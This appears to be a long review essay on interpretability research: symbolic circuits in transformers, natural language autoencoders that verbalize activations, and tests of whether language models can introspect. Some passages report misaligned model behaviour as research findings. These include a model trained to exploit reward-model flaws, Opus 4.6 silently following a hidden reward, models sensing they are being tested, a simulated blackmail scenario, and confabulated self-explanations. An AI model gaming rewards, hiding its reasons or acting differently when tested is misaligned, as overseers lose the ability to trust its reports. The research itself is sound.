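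The variables aren't perfectly abstract either, because the heads' outputs retain traces of the particular tokens. Still, a classifier trained to distinguish ABA from ABB on one set of tokens was more than 98% accurate on a completely different set, so part of each output must be abstract.

In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, Wessel found the same stages in three model families, even when prompts had too few examples for the models to do well. When a prompt contained no examples, patching in activations from prompts with more examples raised accuracy from 1% to 56%. The patched activations must therefore carry the rule in a form that the rest of the circuit can use without examples in the prompt.

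Good performance doesn't guarantee such a mechanism. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks on ABA and ABB sequences and replaced the average activation for one rule with that for the other. In one experiment, they varied how many tokens were restricted during training to appearing only as A or only as B. All the networks were nearly perfect on new sequences of the same kind. But the replacement changed the answer to fit the other rule 98% of the time when no tokens were restricted, and almost never when all of them were. Networks with restricted tokens could apparently succeed by learning which tokens went with which role.

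The small transformers developed symbol abstraction heads, but not the other two kinds of head. They stored the two tokens of the unfinished example in separate subspaces. They rotated these subspaces for one rule but not the other, so the correct token ended up where the output stage would read it. This shows that a geometric operation can apply a rule to variables.

### Following assignments through a program

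In the ABA task, each variable stands for a token. In a program, a variable can also stand for another variable. For example, after "b = 8", "q = b" and "z = q", finding the value of z takes three steps. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a transformer with 37.8 million parameters on 450,000 programs of this kind. Each program had 16 assignments, many of them irrelevant, and a final line naming the variable to evaluate.

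Training went through three phases. For the first 800 steps, the model learned only that the answer is a digit, and it was right about 12% of the time. Accuracy then jumped to 56% as the model learned to give the number on the first line, or sometimes the second. This shortcut often works because long chains tend to start near the top of a program. After step 14,000, accuracy began to rise again and eventually exceeded 99.9% for chains of one to four steps.

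To trace the final mechanism, Wu and colleagues changed the number at the start of a chain and patched the resulting activations into the original program. In the example above, the value moves from the "8" to the "b" on the next line, then to the "q" below it, and finally to the query, each step occurring in a later layer. One head in layer 8 helped with both the second and third steps, which suggests that the model reuses an operation instead of learning a separate one for each step. They also identified small subspaces for numbers and for variable names. Swapping only the contents of these subspaces between programs had the intended effect 92% of the time for numbers and 87% for names.

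The model kept its shortcut. When the answer is on the first line, the earliest layers still move the number almost directly to the end of the prompt, and the step-by-step mechanism overrides the shortcut only when necessary. Nearly perfect accuracy therefore hides two methods, only one of which follows variables. The account is also incomplete for four-step chains, where the patching effect disappeared after the second step.

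### Remembering who loves what

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied a similar problem in ordinary sentences. If Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, a model needs to connect each person with the right country. They proposed that the model gives each person and the matching country a shared binding identifier made of two vectors. It adds one vector to the activation for "Alice" and the other to the activation for "France", and uses a different pair for "Bob" and "Thailand". To answer a question about Alice, the model finds the country with the same identifier. Addition is enough here because each word has its own position in the residual stream, whereas a single vector for a whole sentence needs another way to keep the words separate.

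When the experimenters exchanged the identifiers of the two countries, accuracy fell from at least 99% to at most 3%, because the model now placed Alice in Bangkok. Exchanging the people's identifiers as well restored accuracy to at least 97%, while random vectors of the same length had no effect. Identifiers taken from a task about fruit also worked for capitals, with 80% accuracy where guessing would give 33%. The identifiers are not fully discrete, since blends of two identifiers also work as identifiers and the model confuses those that are close together.

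These texts contained only two or three pairs, and later researchers concluded that models retrieve a pair by its place in the order. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that this works poorly for longer lists, where models also rely on two other mechanisms. To tell the three apart, they used pairs of texts like these:

- Original: "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea." The question is what Tim loves.
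- Alternative: "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea." The question is what Ann loves.

The experimenters took the activation at the end of the alternative text, just before the model retrieves its answer, and patched it into the original. The model's new answer reveals what the activation specified:

| Mechanism | What the activation specifies | Answer in the original text |
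|---|---|---|
| Positional | the second pair | jam |
| Lexical | whatever goes with Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | the word "pie" itself | pie |

In lists of 20 groups, the positional mechanism dominated at the beginning and end. In the middle it explained only about 20% of the answers, and many others came from groups near the one it specified. Gur-Arieh and colleagues described this with a formula that adds a bell curve around the specified position to a sharp peak for each of the other mechanisms. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the formula scored 0.95 against the answer probabilities of a small Gemma model. A single peak at the specified position scored 0.44, worse than treating all groups as equally likely (0.50). The same mixture appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

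The reflexive mechanism is necessary because attention only looks backwards. In "Tim loves tea", the vector at "Tim" can't contain anything about "tea", so a model asked who loves tea can't search for a name marked with "tea". It needs a pointer to "Tim" instead. To check that the patched activation contained a pointer and not the answer itself, the experimenters used an alternative text whose answer, such as "cod", did not occur in the original. The model did not answer "cod", presumably because the pointer's target was missing from the original text. When they patched one layer later, after retrieval, the model answered "cod".

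A pointer picks out one of the model's own activations, but that doesn't make it a second-order representation. Later layers use it only to fetch a word, and if it is wrong, the model makes a mistake about who loves what. Conventional programs also follow memory addresses without describing their own memory.

### Computing with a position on a circle

Some concepts have an order that matters to calculation. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange days of the week and months of the year in circles. To find these circles, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a few directions at a time, and grouped similar directions.

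A two-dimensional feature is interesting only if it is more than two separate features. Separate features might vary independently, like latitude and longitude, or never occur together, like directions for different breeds of dog. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift can split it in either of these ways. The coordinates of points on a circle are not independent, because one coordinate restricts the other to at most two values.

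A network could calculate with such a feature by rotation, like a hand moving around a clock. If the seven days are spaced 360/7 ≈ 51.4° apart, with Monday at 0°, then Friday is at 205.7°. Adding four days to Friday means turning another 205.7°, to 411.4°, which is the same position as 51.4°, or Tuesday. The network would need no separate step for starting a new week, because a full turn returns to the same position.

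A network stores coordinates, not angles, but it can add angles *a* and *b* with two standard identities:

cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*

sin(*a* + *b*) = sin *a* cos *b* + cos *a* sin *b*

Friday and "four days" both have the coordinates (−0.90, −0.43), and the identities give about (0.62, 0.78), the coordinates of Tuesday. To choose an answer, the network can multiply the result's coordinates by those of each day and add the products. Tuesday scores 1, Monday and Wednesday score 0.62, and the other days score below zero.

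Earlier researchers had found this method in small networks trained only on arithmetic that wraps around. Engels and colleagues intervened on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and concluded that these models use them to calculate with days and months. Their experiments don't establish that the models use these particular identities. A circular arrangement alone also doesn't imply that a model uses the circle. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites work by Feucht and colleagues in which a model represented a cyclic concept as a circle but did not use the circle to calculate.

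### Seven states or a continuous week

Circles are one kind of manifold, a curve or surface on which a model arranges related concepts. Researchers have also reported a helix for numbers and an arrangement of colors that matches how people perceive them. According to Gupta and colleagues, Bhalla and colleagues (2026) treat continuous manifolds as something feature-discovery methods should recover. But researchers draw a manifold by fitting a curve through a limited number of points, so the positions between those points may not represent anything.

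Engels and colleagues reported that early times of day shift a day's activation towards the previous day and late times shift it towards the next, as if the circle represented continuous time. Gupta and colleagues tested this in Llama-3.1-8B by moving the activation for a day around the circle in equal steps at an early layer. The output changed little near each of the seven days and quickly between them. Part of this effect came from the model's tendency to produce the names of days, but a weaker effect remained when they excluded those words.

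This is close to the test of discreteness that the tensor product experiments lacked, and the representations of the days largely pass it. The result is also compatible with the clock method, because moving by whole days always ends at one of the seven states.

The spaces between the days do not seem to represent time. Clock times moved the activation at most 6.3° around the circle, about as far as phrases such as "very rainy" did, while neighboring days are at least 44° apart. The model represents the hour in another direction, almost at right angles to the plane of the circle. After "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", steering the activation around the circle had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted, but steering it along the part of the difference between early and late times that lies outside that plane changed the prediction by one or two hours.

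Models may still represent other concepts on continuous manifolds. Engels and colleagues describe a small transformer whose activations represent the probability of each possible next token, a quantity that varies continuously.

### Where the symbolic description stops

The circuits' strongest evidence is for structure-sensitive use. The model applies the rule even to a sequence such as "ptest yi ptest", which is almost certainly new to it, unlike the withheld pairs in the tensor product experiments. The states' content can also be wrong, since a patch can make a model treat an ABA prompt as ABB.

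The evidence for the other criteria is more mixed. Models bind names to drinks, but less reliably for items in the middle of a long list. They reuse binding identifiers across tasks, but their variables keep traces of particular tokens. Their representations of the days of the week are largely discrete, whereas binding identifiers blend into one another.

The errors in long lists bear on Smolensky's claim that symbolic descriptions of networks are only approximately true. The bell curve predicts that mistakes will come from neighboring pairs, but a rule such as "return whatever goes with Ann" does not. The blurred signal also helps the model find the right answer, and without it the formula's similarity to the model falls from 0.95 to 0.67. The rule alone therefore leaves out part of the method, even though Fodor and Pylyshyn could attribute the blur to an imperfect medium.

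Griffiths and colleagues expect networks to fall somewhere between implementing traditional symbol systems and differing from them so much that theories should abandon symbols. Even a single activation can be both symbolic and numerical. When Llama reads "It was 9 pm on Wednesday", its vector at "Wednesday" represents both the day, which behaves much like one of seven symbols, and the hour, which the model can adjust by degrees.

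## Translating activations into sentences

DISCOVER works only if the researcher already knows the fillers and roles, and circuit tracing requires texts that differ in a specific way. When a model does something unexpected, nobody may know what to look for. The logit lens and a newer, related method, the Jacobian lens, can be used without knowing this, but they give only lists of single words. Several groups have therefore given activations to a language model and had it describe the contents in sentences.

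### Earlier translators

The first methods used models with no special training. Patchscopes and SelfIE, both from 2024, insert an activation into a prompt in place of a word's vector and have the model explain that "word". The results depend on details such as the strength of the inserted vector. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) used SelfIE for comparison, trying each vector at five strengths and counting only the best description.

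LatentQA trained a model to describe activations in words, using questions whose answers researchers knew from an instruction in the original conversation. For example, if the instruction was to discuss quantum mechanics, the model learned to answer questions about the assistant's behavior from an activation alone. Activation oracles extended this training data, which *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) lists as LatentQA's questions, yes/no classification questions, and the prediction of tokens before or after the activation.

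This kind of training requires knowing what the activation contains. A question can also suggest its own answer. If we ask an oracle whether a model inferred that its user speaks Russian, the oracle may answer yes because the question makes that seem plausible.

### A round trip through English

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) describes a way to train without known answers. The method uses three copies of a language model. The target stays fixed and supplies activations. The activation verbalizer turns an activation into four or five snippets of text, called an explanation. The activation reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one under study, turns the explanation back into an activation. The reconstructor receives only the text, so a close match between its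 output and the original activation means that the text carried much of the information.

If **h** is the original activation, *z* an explanation that the verbalizer writes for it, and R(*z*) the reconstruction, the loss is

*L* = average of ‖**h** − R(*z*)‖²

over many activations and explanations, with all activations rescaled to length 1. The reported score is the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus *L* divided by the error from always guessing the average activation. If that guess has an error of 0.5 and the reconstructions have an error of 0.15, the score is 0.7.

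Training has four steps, and the last three repeat:

1. **Warm start.** A fresh copy of the model writes nonsense about an activation, because it has never met one in place of a word. So Claude Opus 4.5 reads pieces of text and lists what a language model would be "thinking about" where each piece ends. The verbalizer learns to write these lists from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the lists.
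2. **Writing.** The verbalizer writes explanations for a new batch of activations.
3. **Reconstruction.** The reconstructor turns them back into activations and adjusts its weights to reduce the error.
4. **Reward.** The verbalizer receives a higher reward for a smaller error, and reinforcement learning makes well-rewarded explanations more likely. Reinforcement learning is necessary because the verbalizer affects the error only through its choice of words, which ordinary training can't adjust directly.

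The loss does not require readable text. In some early runs without the warm start, the explanations became garbled while the reconstructions improved. The final method also penalizes the verbalizer for drifting too far from its initial way of writing.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained autoencoders for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, each on a single layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. Scores were about 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and rose to between 0.6 and 0.8 with further training. To check whether the verbalizer and reconstructor were using a private code, they tried paraphrasing the explanations, translating them into French and shuffling their bullet points. Each change lowered the scores only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

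Five tests measured whether the explanations also became more informative. Each used activations that should contain predictable information, such as a user's occupation. All three autoencoders improved during training, though sometimes only a little. On one classification test, the score for Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. A model that read the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so the tests are useful mainly for comparing autoencoders.

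Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, have better evidence that explanations can add information. They asked Qwen3-8B to identify a blogger's age group, a book's period or an essay writer's native language. For almost all of 32 wordings of the request, the model was more accurate when it read explanations of a few of its own activations than when it read the document itself. Its activations therefore contained information that it didn't use when asked directly.

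### From a rabbit to a mouse

In one published example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyme, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it completed with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the explanation repeatedly mentioned a rabbit as a likely ending.

To test whether this reflected a plan, they edited the explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and subtracting the original from the edited one gave a direction **Δ**. They then steered the model at the line break:

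**h** → **h** + α‖**h**‖ **Δ**/‖**Δ**‖

α sets the strength of the steering. When α was 0.5 or more, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction, instead of adding a direction, had no effect on Opus 4.6. In Haiku 3.5, this replacement consistently produced "mouse", but only with an autoencoder for the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

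The steering might simply have made the word "mouse" more likely, since it was in the edited text. Another experiment avoids this problem. A system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation of one token at the end of the formula, and steered with the difference at that token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and steering with a random vector had less effect. The behavior is fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

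These edits show that states at the chosen positions affect the output, and that the wording of an explanation can predict how. They don't establish what kind of states these are. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that the state in the number experiment could be a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions or a disposition towards a particular answer. Steering would have the same effect in each case.

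### False details and missing facts

The explanations often contain false details. Anthropic's plain-language announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), describes an explanation that included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" as if it were in the text, which it wasn't. More often, the mistakes are close to the truth. For a passage about Korean historical records, an explanation included the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a relevant source that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about themes were more reliable than claims about details, and that claims repeated across neighboring tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training.

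Bazzani and Mossing reduced the false claims by having another model check the explanations and reward true claims during a short final phase of training. When they did this throughout training, the verbalizer became vague and noncommittal, which made its statements less likely to be false.

An explanation's content also depends on which layer the activations come from. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their method on a version of Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Its training documents described these flaws as the findings of a fictitious Oxford study. Explanations from just before the middle of the network mentioned reward-model flaws, and sometimes the study itself. Explanations from two-thirds of the way through mentioned specific biases, but not the idea that connected them. Bazzani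 and Mossing also saw differences between layers when they added a concept to Qwen3-8B at layer 12. Their verbalizer reported the concept more reliably from activations at layers 12 and 18 than from layer 24, where they had trained it. A version that read 28 layers at once was more sensitive to such early additions.

Explanations can omit information that is in the activation. Denamganaï gave two models multiple-choice questions with hints, such as a professor's opinion, and also ran the questions without the hints to see which answers the hints had changed. A linear probe on the activation could detect whether a hint had caused the answer, with scores between 0.72 and 0.87 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. None of the 465 explanations for Qwen2.5-7B or the 630 for Gemma 3 12B mentioned a hint. Denamganaï read explanations at only one position, so explanations at other positions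 might mention the hint.

Bazzani and Mossing suggest three possible reasons for omissions: the activation lacks the information, the training doesn't reward reporting it, or the verbalizer hasn't yet learned to report it. The probe rules out the first reason in Denamganaï's experiment. There is some evidence for the second. In Bazzani and Mossing's runs, the explanations became less useful for identifying a book's period or a method of solving a math problem, even as reconstruction kept improving. The verbalizer has limited space, and training rewards it more for filling that space with whatever best identifies the vector.

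### Good reconstructions from false sentences

Suppose a verbalizer swaps the words "cat" and "dog" in its explanations, and the reconstructor swaps them back before reading. The reconstructions are as good as before, but every explanation that mentions a cat or a dog is now wrong. Denamganaï proves in general that no reconstruction score can distinguish such a verbalizer and reconstructor from a pair that uses words correctly. The warm start makes a wholesale swap unlikely, and the paraphrasing tests are evidence against it. Both are reasons to trust the explanations, but neither comes from the reconstruction score.

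Denamganaï also describes an experiment in which Michael Zhang and Alex Turner gave one verbalizer a warm start with implausible descriptions and another a warm start with ordinary ones. After full training, their reconstruction scores were 0.68 and 0.70, but another model judged 0.7% of the first verbalizer's claims to be plausible, compared with 7.6% of the second's. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reverses claims one at a time and measures how much worse the reconstruction becomes. In some cases the reconstruction depended on the wording of a false claim.

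A more practical test by Denamganaï shows that the explanations are much better at identifying a conversation than at describing it accurately. A language model used an explanation to pick out a true account of a conversation from among false ones. When the false accounts described other conversations, it scored 0.86 for Qwen on the same scale from 0.5 to 1. When they were copies of the true account with one or two details changed, it scored 0.62. It scored 0.56 on these edited accounts even with an explanation from the wrong conversation, because their wording contained clues to which account was true. The right explanation thus closed about 12% of the gap between 0.56 and a perfect score, or about 25% in the same test on Gemma. Giving the language model the conversation itself closed more than 90%.

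Šekrst and Geld argue that we should expect this from training on reconstruction. Suppose an explanation reads "this state responds to words like 'sorry', and it is the model deciding to soften bad news". The first half may be enough to reconstruct the state. The second half affects the score only if it makes the reconstruction more or less accurate, so a false account of the state's purpose could score as well as a true one.

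The distinction matters for one of the method's main uses, detecting when a model suspects it is being tested. Anthropic's announcement reports that explanations indicated such a suspicion on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of ordinary conversations on claude.ai. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also showed that steering and more realistic prompts generally changed the rate in the expected direction. These results are good evidence that some state tracks the difference between tests and ordinary use. But a state representing that a prompt sounds artificial could produce the same results, even if the model had no belief about being tested.

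### Whether the activation or the translator supplies the sentence

Translating an activation into a sentence doesn't show that the activation had sentence-like content. The verbalizer would write sentences about any vector, even a random one, because it is prompted to produce text and learned a style from its warm start. For example, a verbalizer could describe the two-number activation (4, 2) from the toy model of French and English texts as "The passage is in French and concerns cats". The activation is only a position in a plane, without the subject and two predicates of that sentence.

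The rabbit experiment doesn't show that the activation had a sentence's structure either. If the activation were a plain sum of directions for "rabbit", "rhyme" and "animal", replacing one direction with another would work just as well. A better test would rearrange the words without changing them. For example, researchers could edit "even numbers earn a reward and odd numbers a penalty" to "odd numbers earn a reward and even numbers a penalty". A plain sum would be the same for both sentences, so the edit should have no effect unless the activation also encodes how the words are arranged.

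Even a successful edit of this kind would not prove that the original activation was structured, because the reconstructor is a language model and could create the structure itself when it reads the sentence. Researchers would also need to compare the edited activation with one from a prompt that really does reward odd numbers. The tensor product experiments are better evidence of structure because their formula contains no knowledge of grammar, and McCoy and colleagues tested it on pairs they had left out of the fitting.

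The verbalizer can add facts that aren't in the activation. In the test with the fictitious Oxford study, the verbalizer started as a copy of the misaligned model, so an explanation that names the study might draw on information already in the verbalizer's weights. That information alone wouldn't explain why the mentions were most common at the token that marks the start of the assistant's turn. But the activation might contain only a cue, with the verbalizer's weights supplying the details. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found a related problem with earlier methods. On some tasks, descriptions of activations added nothing to what the verbalizer could work out from the target model's input text.

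### How much it helps to be the same model

If a verbalizer's own knowledge matters, a copy of the target might be a better translator than a different model. Li and colleagues tested this by training several models to describe features of Llama-3.1-8B, using existing descriptions as the correct answers. They then tested the models on new features and on full activations, which weren't in the training data.

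| Model writing the descriptions | New features | Full activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, the target's own copy | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, an earlier version | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, with aligned activations | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without training (SelfIE) | 40.1 | 43.3 |

The first score is another model's rating of how well a description matches the reference. The second is a correlation, multiplied by 100, between the activity the description predicts and the real activity. The copy did modestly better than Qwen on features and much better on full activations, where even the untrained copy outperformed Qwen.

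But Llama-3-8B did as well as the copy, so the advantage doesn't depend on using the same model and seems to come from having similar activations. The 70-billion-parameter Llama illustrates this. Its vectors have a different length, so it needs a matrix to convert the smaller model's activations into its own format. The score on full activations was 12.6 when this matrix started out random, and 33.8 when Li and colleagues first trained it to align the two models' activations.

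They also trained Llama-3.1-8B and a copy of Qwen3-8B to predict the results of experiments on Qwen. The Qwen copy predicted the exact result of patching experiments 64.0% of the time, and Llama 54.1%. For the effect of removing a hint from a multiple-choice question, the figures were 83.4% and 58.1%. Without this training, Qwen's figures were 5.0% for patching and 8.9% for hint removal.

The largest of these advantages is weak evidence of access to internal states. In the hint experiment, the predicting model reads the question as text and receives no activation. Qwen's copy has much the same knowledge and habits as Qwen, so it can make its prediction by answering the question itself, as a model can when asked which letter its answer would begin with.

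### A well-placed observer

The method looks more like observation than self-explanation, although Anthropic's announcement describes it as training Claude "to explain its own activations". The verbalizer's prompt begins "You are a meticulous AI researcher" and requests a description of a vector "from a language model". Training has changed the verbalizer's weights, so it is no longer the same network as the target. It receives a stored vector from a computation that has already finished, and its description is never passed back to the target. Li and colleagues likewise acknowledge that their trained copies don't explain themselves in the strictest sense.

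The result for Llama-3-8B suggests that trained copies of a model have an advantage in interpreting its activations because they are so similar to it. In the same way, an identical twin might be unusually good at interpreting a scan of your brain, but you would learn nothing about yourself until the twin told you.

The wording of an explanation can hide the difference between a model's own testimony and an interpretation of its activations. During a simulated test of whether Opus 4.6 would resort to blackmail, an explanation included the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me." It reads like testimony from Opus, but the verbalizer generated the sentence, including the word "me". Šekrst and Geld describe such accounts as third-person interpretation in first-person form. Even if the translation were perfect, most of its content would be about the scenario,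 so the underlying state would still be first-order.

If Peter Carruthers is right about people, a description can be an interpretation and still count as self-knowledge. But a person's interpretation belongs to the same system as the thoughts it concerns, and can change what that person does next. This is the causal connection Smith required for reflection. A model with a built-in verbalizer could have this connection too, if it received the explanations while working on a problem and used them to correct itself. In the rabbit experiment, a description did affect the model it described, but only because researchers had edited the description, converted it into a vector and put that back into the model.

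## Checking self-reports against outside observers and known internals

The simplest alternative to interpreting a model's activations with a verbalizer is to ask the model about itself. A fluent answer may be false, so researchers have checked such answers in two ways. One is to compare the model's claims about itself with another model's claims about it. If the other model has the same information and is just as accurate, there is no evidence of privileged access. The other is to compare the model's claims with an internal fact that the experimenters already know, either because they traced a circuit or because they put the fact there.

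A model can pass either test in several ways. Suppose it correctly says that it would choose the quieter of two apartments. It might have worked out its choice and then described the result, which researchers call self-simulation. It might have retrieved a fact about itself that training stored in its weights, much as people know their own blood type. Or it might have monitored its decision while making it. Only monitoring requires a state that represents another current state, which is necessary for introspection under the strictest definitions.

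### Predicting one's own answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, asked models about answers they had not yet given. For example, a model had to name the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount" without writing the continuation. If it would have written "Fuji", the right answer was "u". Other questions asked whether the model's next number in a sequence would be even, or whether it would pick the more wealth-seeking of two options.

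Without special training, the models did about as well as always giving the most common answer to each type of question. Binder and colleagues then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behavior and tested it on new kinds of prompts. They also trained other models on the same examples of that model's behavior.

| Model whose behavior is being predicted | Predicted by itself | Predicted by the other model |
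|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

GPT-4o and Llama each predict their own behavior better than the other model does, so the difference can't come from one model simply being more capable. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama leveled off at about 35% as it saw more examples, so a shortage of examples doesn't explain the difference either. The older GPT-3.5 had an advantage of less than one percentage point in predicting itself.

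Binder and colleagues also tested whether the models were relying on stored facts about themselves, which would be out of date if their behavior changed. They took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and trained it on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, which changed its behavior on other prompts too. Where its behavior had changed, its predictions matched the new behavior 35.4% of the time and the old behavior 21.7% of the time.

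The models also seem able to estimate how likely their various answers are. If a model would answer "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should assign a 70% probability to "a" as the second character of its answer. On such questions, training on its own behavior reduced Llama's average error from 23.0 to 8.7, although the training examples included only its most likely answers. A GPT-4o trained on Llama's behavior had an average error of 21.3.

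These results fit self-simulation, the mechanism Binder and colleagues propose, in which some layers compute "Fuji" and later ones extract the "u". Self-simulation would also explain why the models couldn't predict the main character of a story they would write, since they can't compute a whole story before writing any of it. Llama's advantage in predicting itself disappeared when the task was to predict whether it would change its answer after a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama was correct 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o was correct about Llama 76.5% of the time.

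Self-simulation is a real form of privileged access, but a model that works out "Fuji" and then "u" doesn't need any state about itself.

### Judging grammar with and without words

A model's answers might match its own behavior better than they match another model's simply because no other model is as similar to it. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) therefore tested whether a model's answers match its own behavior better than that of a nearly identical model. They used 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, including versions of OLMo that differed only in their random initialization. None had been trained to predict its own behavior.

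The main experiment used pairs of sentences in which a small change makes one sentence ungrammatical. A model's preference between sentences S₁ and S₂ can be measured without asking it anything:

direct preference = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

Song, Mahowald and Hu compared the probabilities a model assigns to sentences with its answers to questions such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" If the model used its own probabilities to answer, its answers should match the preferences implied by those probabilities better than those implied by a nearly identical model's probabilities.

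Asking a model which sentence was grammatical and measuring its preference directly both identified the right sentence well above chance, but the two methods often disagreed. On the 294 pairs that left room for disagreement, the correlation between a model's answers and its direct preferences was never above 0.25. A model's answers matched the preferences of very similar models about as well as they matched its own. The result was the same when models chose the better next word, even in nonsense sentences and random strings of words, where there was no right answer for the models to agree on.

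This is good evidence that the models didn't answer by consulting their own probabilities, but weaker evidence that they can't, because the questions were about English rather than about the models. A model that has learned English grammar doesn't need to consult its probabilities, and should ignore them whenever they favor the wrong sentence. A fairer test would be to ask the model which sentence it would be more likely to write.

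### Guessing one's own temperature

A model's temperature controls how randomly it chooses words. The software that runs the model divides every token's score by the temperature before applying the softmax. A temperature near zero almost always produces the most likely token, while a high one makes unlikely tokens more common. The setting has no effect inside the network's layers, so a model can detect it only from the words it has already written.

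When Comșa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 to estimate its sampling temperature, it usually answered that it had none. They then had it write a short sentence about elephants and infer from that sentence whether its temperature was high or low. They counted a correct answer as a minimal case of introspection.

Song and colleagues, who define introspection as an advantage over outsiders in knowing one's own state, repeated the experiment with four newer GPT and Gemini models. They varied the temperature from 0 to 2 and asked for a "factual" sentence, a "crazy" one or simply a sentence. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, regardless of the actual setting. In a second experiment, each model also judged sentences that it or another model had written earlier. The models were no better at judging their own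 temperature than another model's, and did no better than chance on either.

Judgments at chance level don't meet even Comșa and Shanahan's lightweight definition, which requires a self-report to be accurate. But the original Gemini models were no longer available for the repeat. Comșa and Shanahan had chosen Gemini Pro 1.0 over version 1.5 because its writing varied more with temperature. If a model's style hardly changes with temperature, its text provides little basis for judging the setting.

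A model could have an advantage in this task because it has just computed a probability for every possible next word. It could use these to detect that many words in its sentence had low probabilities, while an outsider would have to estimate the probabilities with a different network. The results give no sign that the models use this information.

### Two accounts of 36 + 59

An outside observer doesn't help if it would make the same mistake as the model. The best-known example of such a mistake comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, in which Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers. They built a model in which up to 30 million features replaced the MLP neurons, traced how those features affect one another on a given prompt, and tested the resulting hypotheses by suppressing features in the original model.

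For 36 + 59, researchers found two parallel paths in the model. One estimates the sum: features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum of about 92. The other uses only the last digits. A feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activates a feature for sums that end in 5. Together, the paths give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. The estimate could be anywhere between 90 and 100 without changing the result.

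When asked how it got 95, Haiku answered that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens, which is the method taught in school. The method is correct, but nothing in the traced circuit carries a 1, so Haiku's account of its own computation was a confabulation.

The mismatch makes sense given how models learn. They learn to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, but they learn to do addition through whatever internal steps reduce prediction error. ByteByteGo's newsletter article *How Anthropic's Claude Thinks* goes further than the evidence when it concludes that the part of Claude that writes explanations has no access to these steps. Someone who asks how to get 95 usually wants the schoolbook method, so a model with some information about its own steps might still describe that method.

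The circuit also has limits as a standard for checking the model's explanation. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even then captures only a small part of the mechanism. Here, though, the difference between the two accounts is too large for missing details to explain. That difference is also specific to answers the model gives at once. If Haiku had first written out the sum in columns, the same explanation might have been accurate.

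### Preferences that experimenters put there

Instead of discovering an internal fact, experimenters can create one. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices for 100 characters, the method that Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau later used to look for shared causes of choices and reports. Macbeth, for example, was always choosing between condos. Each character had five random weights between −100 and 100, one for each attribute of the options, and chose the option with the higher total:

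total = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₅a₅

Each *w* is the weight on an attribute, and each *a* is the option's value for that attribute. With a weight of 80 for natural light and −20 for quiet, a condo that scores 0.9 for light and 0.2 for quiet gets 72 − 4 = 68 from those two attributes. A condo that scores 0.5 for light and 0.9 for quiet gets 40 − 18 = 22.

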